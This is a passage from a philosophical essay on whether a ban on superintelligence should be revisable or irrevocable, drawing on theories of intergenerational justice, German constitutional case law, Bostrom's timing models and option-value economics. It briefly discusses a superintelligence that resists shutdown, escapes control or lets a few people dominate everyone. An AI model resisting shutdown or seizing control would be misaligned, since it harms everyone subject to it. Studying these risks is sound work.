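
If no majority may abolish the conditions of self-government, the officials who enforce a ban may not abolish them either. This rules out enforcement powers that would themselves end self-government, such as a power to cancel elections or surveillance so thorough that no opposition could organise. It would also count against an AI-run police force able to stop protests before they began, which is part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Loewenstein's political police might be tolerable for a few years,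 but a ban that needed such a force permanently would destroy the self-government it was meant to protect.

The argument doesn't require silencing the ban's opponents either. In its 2017 judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court held that a party may challenge individual parts of the constitution without risking prohibition. A party that wanted to lift a superintelligence ban should have the same freedom, unlike Hondurans who faced prison for campaigning for presidential re-election. But if the ban were irrevocable, the party would have no lawful way to lift it, even if it won every seat in parliament.

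## Does justice towards future people require leaving them the choice?

Politicians who want a ban often describe it as a duty to their descendants. In the LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a Labour politician asks for an international prohibition "for the foreseeable future" and argues that Britain needs regulation to safeguard future generations. Those generations might also have a claim to decide for themselves.

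A rule can be just without being legitimate. A political theorist writing on the Edinburgh University Press blog (2024) complains that people who discuss only justice between generations treat legitimacy as secondary. The living could give later people everything they deserve and still have no right to rule them. But if justice entitles later people to decide about superintelligence for themselves, no legislature today has the right to take that decision away.

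### Just institutions and enough to live on

John Rawls, an American philosopher, gave the first systematic account of justice between generations in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, his just savings principle has two stages. Until a society can sustain just institutions, each generation must save something towards them. Once those institutions are secure, justice requires no further saving, but each generation must help preserve them. To find the right rate of saving, Rawls imagines people who do not know which generation they belong to. They choose the principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

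A superintelligence that ended self-government would destroy what this principle protects, so Rawls's view strongly supports a ban while the danger is serious. In *Cambiamento climatico e generazioni future*, Piroli and Ali make a similar argument from Rawls about climate change, concluding that today's institutions have a duty to prevent later political catastrophes. On Rawls's view, later people would also have little reason to complain about lost wealth, since a society with secure institutions doesn't owe its descendants continued growth. So far, even an irrevocable ban seems acceptable.

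The difficulty comes from asking what people would want earlier generations to have done. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. That year the biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned in a letter to *Science* that nobody can call back a new form of life. The council let the work resume under safety rules in 1977, and by 1982 people with diabetes could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria. Few people today would blame the council for its caution, but people would have reason to blame it if it had somehow made the ban irrevocable. People who did not know which generation they belonged to might still allow irrevocable bans on technologies that could kill everyone. But a generation would have to identify those technologies before anybody had built them, and Chargaff's warning sounded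 much like today's warnings about superintelligence.

Sufficiency views hold that the living must make sure later people have enough, though not necessarily as much as others have. *Basic Needs and Sufficiency* defends a version based on needs such as drinkable water, food and health care. Meyer and Roser (2009), in *Enough for the Future*, favour sufficiency partly because it measures harm against a fixed threshold. On this measure, a policy can harm people even if they would never have existed without it.

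People can probably meet their basic needs without superintelligence, so on this view neither kind of ban looks unjust at first. Health care may be an exception. If only a superintelligence could stop an epidemic, an irrevocable ban would keep people below the threshold, while a revisable ban would not, provided they could repeal it in time.

A sufficiency theory based only on rights to a sufficient life may also give no reason to prefer a flourishing future population to an empty planet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that merely possible people have no right to be born. A superintelligence that killed everyone in 2050 would wrong its victims, but it would not violate the rights of later people, because none would be born.

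Some philosophers fill this gap with duties to the living and the dead. People today may owe it to their predecessors and contemporaries not to wilfully destroy what they inherited, or the practices that long-term projects depend on. Catriona McKinnon argues that creating or accelerating a means of extinction damages human security even if extinction never happens. On her view, a company that raced recklessly to superintelligence would have done wrong even if everyone survived. These arguments strengthen the case for a ban, but they give no reason to keep it after the danger has passed.

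### Equal opportunity and the conservation of options

The British philosopher Brian Barry thought the living owe later generations more than a minimum. In essays from the late 1970s onwards, including "Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice", he argued that no generation has a better claim than another to the earth's resources, so the living should not narrow the range of opportunities open to later people. If they burn the easily extracted oil, he thought, they must compensate with better technology or more capital. He refused to judge the result by how satisfied later people felt. They might learn to enjoy walking on artificial grass among plastic trees, but he thought something terrible would still have happened to them.

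A revisable ban comes close to treating generations equally in Barry's sense. The people of 2026 can decide whether to permit superintelligence, and so can the people of 2060. Under an irrevocable ban, the people of 2026 would give up superintelligence along with everyone after them, but they would deny later generations the choice they had themselves.

If Yuval Noah Harari is right about controllable AI tools, people alive today could use them to compensate later people almost completely for the ban. If he is wrong, it is hard to say what would make up for the lack of a cure that nobody was allowed to look for. Barry would not count later people's contentment as compensation, just as he would not count their liking plastic trees as compensation for the loss of real ones.

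Edith Brown Weiss, an American international lawyer, proposed a principle of conserving options in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). Under this principle, each generation should preserve enough natural and cultural diversity to avoid unduly restricting later people in solving their own problems and satisfying their own values. She also held that no generation should have to predict what its successors will value. An irrevocable ban depends on predicting that nobody will ever have a good enough reason to want a superintelligence.

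However, her principle mainly concerns things that people inherit, such as species, clean water and libraries. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence to pass on, and a ban would not use up a resource. The principle applies more directly to ControlAI's provision for destroying research records. To conserve options, a legislature could seal these records in an archive instead, though somebody might then steal them.

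### Genuine life and an open future

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, was much less concerned with options. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he wrote that people must act in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". When a technology could have ruinous effects, he wanted people to give gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones, an approach he called the heuristics of fear. He thought a person may gamble with his own life but nobody may gamble with humanity's existence. He allowed that people might be justified in staking everything to prevent a supreme evil, but not in the hope of a supreme good.

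Jonas's view is the most favourable to an irrevocable ban. He would not let anyone risk extinction, however many diseases a superintelligence might cure. He also trusted democratic choice less than Rawls or Barry did. *Why democrats should be committed to future generations* quotes his suggestion that "a well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" seemed better suited to such dangers than liberal democracy. But even Jonas's view leaves a reason to allow repeal. If humanity someday needed a superintelligence to survive, keeping the ban would risk extinction, and even a well-intentioned tyranny in 2026 could not know enough about 2150 to rule that out.

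The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended choice more directly, though he was writing about children. "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) describes "rights-in-trust", which a child cannot yet exercise but adults can violate in advance. A six-year-old cannot choose a career, but parents who deny her an education may have chosen for her by the time she grows up. These rights also justify protecting children, who must reach adulthood to have any options. A court may therefore order a blood transfusion that a child's parents refuse on religious grounds.

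Applied to generations, Feinberg's idea supports banning superintelligence while it is dangerous, as parents lock a medicine cabinet while their children are young, but it does not support a permanent ban. Even a temporary ban is harder to justify than the locked cabinet, because parents know more than a six-year-old, whereas the people of 2060 will be adults who probably know far more about AI than anyone does now.

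According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who do not yet exist will have rights when they are alive, and people can act now in ways that will violate those rights. Floris (2026) makes the more complicated argument that distant future people already have some moral status as "expected persons", and therefore some rights, though weaker ones than the living have.

### Domination across generations

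*Egalitarianism across generations* recommends that egalitarians stop comparing what different generations have and instead object to inequality for its effects and the relationships it creates. The relationship between distant generations is one-sided, because people alive today can ruin the prospects of people in 2200, who can do nothing to them in return.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because how he treats her depends on his mood. John Nolt's "Greenhouse Gas Emission and the Domination of Posterity" (2011) and Patrick Taylor Smith's "The Intergenerational Storm" (2013) apply this idea to climate change. Future people cannot vote, bargain or retaliate, so nothing forces the living to take their interests into account.

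Beckman (2016), in *Power and future people's freedom*, disagrees about emissions. He argues that being hurt by climate change is different from being subject to somebody's power to interfere, but that constitutional rules can subject later people to such power under certain conditions. He concludes that constitutional clauses meant to protect future generations from climate change are more likely to contribute to their domination than to prevent it. Katz (2019), in *Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity*, questions whether the theory can be extended to future generations at all.

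Beckman's distinction implies that an irrevocable ban on superintelligence would subject later people to domination, but that a machine that killed everybody would not, because there would be nobody left to dominate. Yet killing people is worse than ruling them without their consent, so domination cannot be all that matters here.

Many of the outcomes that people fear would also leave humanity alive, but under the control of a machine or of the few people who command it. That would be domination in Pettit's sense, by a master who is present every day. The developers would have used their power over later people to impose that master on them. The master could take away any of their choices, not only the one that a ban removes. If there is a serious chance of that outcome, building a superintelligence is a greater exercise of power over later people than banning it irrevocably. If safety research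 made the chance extremely small, the comparison would reverse, because an irrevocable ban is certain to remove a choice.

A revisable ban takes less of the choice away from later people than either a permanent ban or building superintelligence would, because they can repeal it. But the power to repeal gives each generation the choice only until somebody builds a superintelligence. If the people of 2060 repeal the ban and build one, they may settle the matter for the people of 2150, who will have had no more say in that decision than they would have had in an irrevocable ban.

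The best argument from justice for an irrevocable ban is probably that it would protect the people of 2150 from those of 2060. This argument is most persuasive if the people of 2060 will be no better than the present generation at judging the danger. But the ban would also bind the people of 2150, however safe the technology had become. A demanding repeal procedure could give them much of the same protection and still let them lift the ban.

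### Freedom over time in law

UNESCO's member states adopted a Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations towards Future Generations in 1997, and the United Nations still cites it in its common principles on the subject. The Declaration, which is not a treaty, asks the living to protect both later people's freedom of choice and the survival of humankind. These aims usually don't conflict, but they can with superintelligence, because permitting it may endanger survival and an irrevocable ban limits choice. A ban that later people can lift balances the two aims better than permitting superintelligence or banning it forever, though it protects survival only if they are careful about lifting it.

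The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) explains in detail how a law passed now can take away freedom later. It concerned a 2019 climate law that required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030. The law set annual limits until then but left the limits for later years to a government regulation due in 2025. The challengers included children and residents of German islands.

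The judges started from Article 20a of the Basic Law, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for future generations. Parliament had set the climate goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. Since nobody can yet remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere on a large scale, any temperature limit implies a fixed budget of emissions. An official advisory council had estimated Germany's budget from 2020 at 6.7 gigatonnes, for a 67 per cent chance of staying within 1.75°C. The law allowed about 6 gigatonnes by 2030, which would leave less than one gigatonne for all later years.

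Almost everything people do causes some emissions. As the budget runs out, the constitutional duty to protect the climate weighs more heavily against other rights, so the state could eventually have to restrict travel, manufacturing and much else. The 2019 law had therefore helped determine how free people would be in the 2030s. The court called this an "advance interference-like effect" and held that the state had to justify it immediately, because by the time the restrictions arrived, the emissions would be irreversible and a lawsuit might be futile.

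In considering whether the burden was proportionate, the court held that one generation may not consume much of the budget while making little effort to cut emissions, if that would leave later generations with drastic cuts and serious losses of freedom. The size of the budget was too uncertain for the judges to find a breach of Article 20a itself, and they did not find that the state had failed in its duty to protect life and health. But they held that the risk to later freedom was large enough to require precautions, and ordered Parliament to legislate by the end of 2022 for targets beyond 2030, so that people would have time to develop alternatives.

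Verfassungsblog's *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (2023) reads the order as recognising a right to a proportional distribution of freedom over time. The court upheld only the rights of people already alive. It found that the state may have a duty to protect unborn people, but that they do not yet have fundamental rights. The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023), by contrast, start from the view that human rights law is not limited to present generations.

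Supporters of a superintelligence ban can draw a useful argument from the climate order. If companies keep improving AI without limits, the knowledge and equipment needed for a superintelligence may become cheap and widespread. A government that waited until 2045 might have to watch laboratories, universities and private computers far more closely than one that acted in 2026. MIRI's leaders largely share this forecast. If it is right, inaction now would restrict later freedom much as the emissions did. The German Federal Constitutional Court also required legislators to consider sufficiently reliable indications of serious or irreversible environmental harm, even without scientific certainty.

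But the same reasoning counts against an irrevocable ban. A ten-year-old German could complain that such a ban already restricts what she may do at forty, and that by then it would be too late to sue. The restriction would be narrower than severe limits on carbon, since few people want to build a superintelligence, but it would be permanent. The judges also warned that fixing the path of development too early could waste its potential, and they wanted the targets adapted in stages.

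The order probably would not oblige Germany to ban superintelligence. The Basic Law has no equivalent of Article 20a for AI, so campaigners would have to rely mainly on the duty to protect life. The court gives Parliament wide discretion in fulfilling that duty and intervenes only if Parliament has done nothing or its measures are plainly inadequate.

### Counting options

Barry, Brown Weiss and Feinberg all want the living to leave later people a wide range of options, but none provides a simple way to measure that range. Extinction is worse than a ban because it removes every option, while a ban removes one very large one, but this does not show how small a risk of extinction would justify a ban.

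Counting the options does not work either. In "What's Wrong with Negative Liberty" (1979), the philosopher Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had very few traffic lights. Someone who only counted restricted actions might conclude that Albanians were freer, because traffic lights stop people many times a day. Taylor thought this absurd, since some freedoms matter far more than others. Building a superintelligence could also count as one option or as thousands, depending on whether each cure or invention it made possible counted separately.

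The comparison therefore depends on how likely and how valuable the possible futures are. Let *V* be the value of a future without superintelligence, *S* the value that controllable superintelligence would add, and *p* the probability that building superintelligence would destroy everything of value. If the only choices were to build it or ban it irrevocably, building would have the higher expected value when (1 − *p*)(*V* + *S*) > *V*, or equivalently when *S*/*V* > *p*/(1 − *p*). At a risk of 10 per cent, superintelligence would have to increase the future's value by more than a ninth. At 50 per cent, it would have to more than double it.

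This calculation favours the ban too much by assuming that a future without superintelligence is safe, although a pandemic or nuclear war could ruin that future too. It also assumes that gains and losses can be added up, which many theories of justice deny. On a needs-based view, the extra value *S* counts for little once everyone has enough, and Jonas would refuse to weigh it against a risk to humanity's existence. Barry would probably give it more weight, since he cared about opportunities above the minimum.

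Nobody today has a reliable estimate of either *p* or *S*. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent in 2026 might have good evidence by 2060 that it is 0.1 per cent, or closer to 60 per cent. Only a revisable ban would let the people of 2060 act on the new figure.

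## Can a ban wrong people who would not otherwise have existed?

Theories of what the living owe later generations usually assume that a decision made now can leave later people better or worse off. This is hard to show because the decision also affects who those people are. A woman born in 2126 under a ban on superintelligence would almost certainly never have existed without it, so if her life is worth living, it is hard to see how the ban made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

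### Parfit's depletion case

Parfit gave the problem its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He starts from the fact that each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, even a split-second delay would very probably have meant that a different sperm fertilized the egg. Parfit asks how many people could truly say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

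He then imagines a community choosing whether to conserve or deplete its natural resources. If it depletes them, life will be slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. Most people think this is a strong reason to conserve. But people would take different jobs, meet different partners and have children at different times under the two policies, so after two centuries each would have led to an entirely different population. The people who live after depletion have harder lives, but their lives are worth living, and they would never have existed under conservation. Depletion is therefore not worse for them, and it is slightly better for everyone before them. Parfit summarises the person-affecting view as "what is bad must be bad for someone". On this view, the community does nothing wrong by depleting its resources.

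A ban on superintelligence would change who is born in the same way. Superintelligence would affect where people work, how long they live and whom they meet, so a world that built it would soon contain different people from a world that banned it. The first differences would appear about nine months after the vote, because the news would change when a few couples conceived. Suppose the woman born in 2126 falls ill at forty with a disease that only a superintelligence could cure. She may wish that the legislators of 2026 had voted the other way, but then other people would have had the cure and she would never have been born.

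If defenders of an irrevocable ban dismiss complaints from later people because those people would not otherwise have existed, they must also give up the argument that superintelligence would wrong later people. The same reasoning would excuse a company that built a superintelligence recklessly. If the company's machine gave a few people permanent control over everyone else, a person born under their rule in 2126 would owe her existence to the company, and would be no worse off as long as her life was worth living. If the machine caused extinction, there would be no later people to complain.

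### Complaints that do not depend on being worse off

Some philosophers accept that nobody is wronged in these cases. David Heyd thinks that choices about whom to bring into existence are neither permissible nor wrong in the ordinary sense. David Boonin holds that such choices are not wrong if the resulting lives are worth living, and suggests that people think otherwise because a low quality of life usually means that somebody has been made worse off. Heyd points out that a choice can still harm people who would have existed anyway. If a man buries glass in a wood and later has a child who would not have been conceived had he not buried it, the glass may not make his own child worse off, but it can make a neighbour's child worse off.

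A worldwide policy leaves very few such neighbours, because it eventually affects almost everyone's conception. On Heyd's and Boonin's views, legislators could forbid the people of 2126 almost anything, and companies could expose them to almost any misery that left their lives worth living, without wronging them. That is very hard to believe, and most philosophers have looked for another answer.

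One answer is that a choice can harm somebody without leaving her worse off overall. In Seana Shiffrin's example, a man is harmed when a gold bar dropped as a gift hits him, even though the gold more than compensates him. Elizabeth Harman similarly holds that an act harms a child if it causes her pain, disease or early death, even if she could not have existed without them. This would give the victims of a cruel machine a complaint against its makers. It gives less support to a complaint from the woman who falls ill under the ban, because the disease causes her pain and the ban only prevents a cure. If she stays healthy and dies at ninety, she has probably suffered no harm of Harman's kind, even if a superintelligence might have let her live much longer.

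The woman could better base a complaint about authority on her rights. James Woodward describes an agent who refuses to sell Smith a plane ticket because of Smith's race. The plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still violated his right not to suffer racial discrimination. Similarly, if adults have a right to an equal say in the laws they live under, an irrevocable ban could violate the woman's right even though she would not have existed without the ban. A revisable ban would not violate that right, because she could vote to lift the ban.

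Parfit doubted that people keep such rights if they are glad to be alive. An unconscious patient who needs heart surgery has a right not to be cut open, but everyone assumes that he would waive it, and a person whose existence depends on a violation may be in the same position. David Velleman replies that being glad to have been born does not waive a birthright. Another reply is that the patient needs the surgeon to finish the operation, whereas the woman who exists because of the ban would still exist if somebody lifted it in 2166. She can therefore be glad that legislators passed the ban and still object that nobody may repeal it.

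Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is that arguments from rights prove too much. If being born into slavery violates a child's rights, then an enslaved couple who cannot escape would do wrong by having a child, which seems false. By the same reasoning, parents in 2126 would wrong their daughter by having her under an irrevocable ban. Hallie Liberto avoids this result by identifying the wrong as exploitation, which occurs when existing people treat future people unfairly in comparison with themselves. The parents would take no unfair advantage of their daughter, but the legislators of 2026 would deny her a choice they had themselves. "Exploitation" may be too strong a word, because the legislators would gain little.

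Caspar Hare has suggested that complaints can attach to a description instead of a particular person. If a city lets its school decline, the school's pupils get a worse education than its pupils would otherwise have had, even if different families have moved in. Similarly, an irrevocable ban would make the voters of 2126 less powerful than the voters of 2126 would otherwise have been. Parfit doubted that such facts explain what anyone has done to the actual person. His doubt is fair when the complaint is about how well that person's life goes, but it has less force when the complaint is about political authority, because a vote belongs to whoever is a citizen at the time. Legislators who weaken that vote wrong the citizens who later hold it, even without knowing who they will be.

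### What impersonal views add

Parfit concluded that morality must be at least partly impersonal. According to his principle Q, if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. By this principle, depleting resources is bad even though it is bad for nobody. A permanent ban would also be bad if a safe superintelligence would have given an equal number of other people better lives.

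But the number of people would probably differ with and without a ban. Superintelligence might kill everyone, or it might help people settle other planets, and Q does not cover either case. The total view covers both by ranking outcomes according to the summed well-being of everyone who ever lives. But it leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that flourishes. The average view avoids this, but it implies that parents should not have a very happy child if everyone else is even happier. Parfit hoped for a theory without either defect but never found one that satisfied him.

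On the total view, the future is so large that it outweighs almost everything in the present. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, estimates its size. He assumes that the local cluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars and that advanced technology could extract enough computing power from each to run 10²⁵ simulated human minds. Every second of delay in settling the cluster then means the loss of about 10²⁹ potential lives. If only biological humans count, with 10 billion around each star, the loss is still more than 10 trillion lives a second.

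Bostrom argues that these figures favor caution over haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades or centuries would waste only a tiny fraction of what they could support, whereas extinction would waste all of it. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, each percentage point of extinction risk means losing ten million years in expectation. He therefore estimates that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. At that rate, a century-long ban would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

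The calculation favours a ban only if the ban ends. A permanent one would give up billions of years in which superintelligence might have been useful. Bostrom defines an existential risk to include anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, so on his view a permanent ban might itself be the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent. This depends on whether people could settle other stars without superintelligence. His paper is about advanced technology in general, and if people could do so, only more slowly, even a permanent ban would sacrifice fairly little by his figures.

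Suppose that a ban cannot wrong people who would not otherwise have existed, and that a future without superintelligence would be worth almost nothing compared with one that has it. A revisable ban would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more percentage points than the chance that it would never be lifted. For example, a ban that cut the risk from 20 per cent to 5 would raise the chance of a good outcome from 80 per cent to about 86, even with a one-in-ten chance that nobody ever lifted it. An irrevocable ban would reduce the chance of a good outcome to zero.

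Waiting also has a downside on impersonal views, because a pandemic or a nuclear war could destroy humanity in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder weighs that background danger against the danger from superintelligence. In the model, it is best to stop waiting once another year of safety research would raise the chance of a safe launch by no more than a year of other dangers would lower the chance of surviving until launch. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warns that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk.

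On impersonal views, a permanent ban could be a mistake even if it left nobody worse off. But these views don't identify anyone with a right to object, since the people who would have lived around other stars will never exist. They are therefore relevant mainly to whether a ban is wise, not whether it is legitimate.

### People who are already alive

The puzzle does not arise for people alive today, since they exist whatever legislators decide. Some have illnesses that a superintelligence might cure, and a ban that prevents the cure makes them worse off in the ordinary sense. Others would die if a superintelligence went wrong.

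*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people now alive. Bostrom rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and compares it instead to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some great advance, everyone now alive will die within a century or so.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. He assumes that the average person would live 40 more years without it. He also assumes that, if the launch succeeds, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching increases average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success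 added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

A more realistic version allows people to wait while research makes a launch safer. Expected years of life from a launch at time *t* are then

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), *p*₀ the initial risk of catastrophe and *r* the rate at which research reduces it. The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The table gives the delay that maximises the total, using figures from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

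| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

Never launching is best only if the risk is extreme and research does nothing to reduce it. The best policy is more cautious if people care less about distant years than about near ones. With a discount of 3 per cent a year, never launching is best even at a risk of 50 per cent if safety does not improve. If the risk falls by 0.1 per cent a year, the best delay is 142 years, which amounts to never for people now alive. The model does not reflect this because it assumes the same yearly chance of dying at every age, so about 3 per cent of today's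 population would still be alive after 142 years.

Bostrom thinks safety research would advance fastest once developers had a nearly finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. ControlAI's ban on development would rule this out. Bostrom also worries that a pause meant to be short could become a permanent ban. The people who control the launch might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and when the planned date came, a new group might have its own reasons to delay.

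An early launch would benefit some people more than others. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would justify launching sooner. If an 80-year-old is dying of cancer, a revisable ban that Parliament lifts in 2060 is as final for her as an irrevocable one. Her claim therefore counts against any long ban, largely regardless of whether later people can repeal it. Her claim would be weaker if ordinary medicine or less capable AI could provide the treatment she needs. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could justify waiting much longer, perhaps 50 years.

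Critics object mostly to what the model leaves out. In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that people also want their children to be happy and the world to continue. He says that in Bostrom's surgery analogy, a planner decides and the patient's wishes do not matter. Bostrom replies that analysing the odds can help a patient who still makes the final decision. He adds that he does not regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and he writes in the paper that its results do not on their own support any particular policy.

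Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objects in the same discussion that earlier generations could have used this reasoning to risk everything on a slim hope of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a good objection to setting policy by the model alone. If a medieval alchemist had offered a 5 per cent chance of living 1,400 years and a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone, the simple version of the model would have favoured accepting.

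Even modest concern for later people greatly lengthens the best delay. One reader re-ran the model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to protect future generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years, which by the model's formula would lower the risk at launch from 19 per cent to about 6. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the best delay is at least 28 years in every case. It is unclear how much people would sacrifice. Another commenter cites a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked plainly, did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad.

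The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent, because a patient risks only her own life, while a company that launched a superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of healthy people who had refused.

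The dying therefore have a genuine complaint about a ban, but other living people have an equally genuine complaint about the risk, so the dying do not get a veto. Both groups can vote and argue now. If the majority chooses a ban, the dying will have lost a political dispute they took part in, while anyone born in 2126 will have had no part in it.

### What could she say against us?

The woman who falls ill in 2166 could not truthfully say that the legislators of 2026 had made her life worse than it would otherwise have been. She could not say this about their choice of an irrevocable ban over a revisable one either, because that choice would also have affected who was born. If the ban had prevented extinction, she and everyone she knew would have reason to be grateful for it.

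But she could say that the ban was making her worse off now. By 2166 she already exists, and if lifting the ban would let doctors save her, keeping it would lead to her death. Under a revisable ban, her complaint would be against her fellow citizens, who could lift the ban but had decided not to. They might have a good answer, such as evidence that superintelligence was still too dangerous, and she could try to change their minds.

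Under an irrevocable ban, her fellow citizens could truthfully reply that they had no power to help, even if they all agreed with her and had found a way to build a superintelligence safely. Her complaint would then be against the legislators who had denied them that power. Those legislators could not justify the ban by saying that she owed them her existence. A mother could say the same to her grown daughter, but that would not entitle the mother to choose her daughter's medical treatment.

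## Is a ban easier to undo than superintelligence?

Many supporters of a ban argue that when nobody knows which choice is right, people should make the one they can undo. If a ban turns out to be unnecessary, a parliament can repeal it, and people will get the benefits of superintelligence some decades late. But a company that builds a superintelligence nobody can control can't undo its mistake.

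The claim about superintelligence is fairly strong. Browne writes that leading scientists see no technical way to control an AI more intelligent than people, whereas a nuclear weapon is an instrument and cannot resist a shutdown. He also recalls that scientists feared the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculated before going ahead that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence. His argument doesn't cover every superintelligence, since people could presumably switch off one that they controlled, though they could not easily make everyone forget how to build another.

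The claim that a ban can be undone is true of an ordinary statute, at least on paper, but false of an irrevocable ban. The argument as it stands therefore supports only bans that later people can lift. Defending an irrevocable ban on grounds of caution requires a further premise, which the economics of irreversible decisions helps to identify.

### The value of waiting

Economists first worked out the theory for forests and roads. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) treats environmental damage as uncertain and assumes that people may learn more about it. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) retells its example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could preserve for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. If they preserve the forest this year, they can still log it next year, but they can't undo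 logging. When they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, a small expected profit doesn't justify logging now. Arrow and Fisher conclude that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should be "adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails".

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average and pick the option with the higher total make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. The averages leave out a planner's ability to wait and act on what she learns.

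Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value of keeping alternatives open. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the narrower term "quasi-option value" for the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher listed three conditions for quasi-option value, which Sunstein quotes: the costs and benefits are uncertain, time may reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible. Superintelligence clearly meets the first and third conditions, but it is harder to say whether people would learn enough during a ban to meet the second.

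If people would learn nothing by waiting, waiting has no option value. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay can still help if the action becomes more beneficial in the meantime, as superintelligence would if researchers used the time to make it safer. The essay also warns that delay often reduces the total benefits and sometimes means missing an opportunity altogether.

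Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is reasonable for a forest, because a ranger can count visitors without cutting down any trees. But a strict ban on superintelligence could prevent safety researchers from studying the nearly finished systems that Bostrom expects them to learn the most from.

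*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. A company learns about a technology's dangers by scaling it up and by letting time pass. It can never scale the technology back down, and it may care too little about harm to everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap that the regulator moves as evidence comes in, protects against the worst case as well as any policy can. Of the policies that protect this well, it is the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon later.

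An irrevocable ban is a cap that stays fixed whatever the evidence, so a regulator who discovered a safe design would want to abandon the ban. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator reasons correctly and wants the same things throughout, while supporters of an irrevocable ban worry that later regulators will reason badly or want different things.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because people have since learned a great deal from more powerful systems without significant harm. That is a fair point about those systems, but it doesn't show that the next one will be safe, and people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), responds to the suggestion that governments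 wait and pause later. It recommends conservative limits over the risk of overshooting, because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities.

### A worked example

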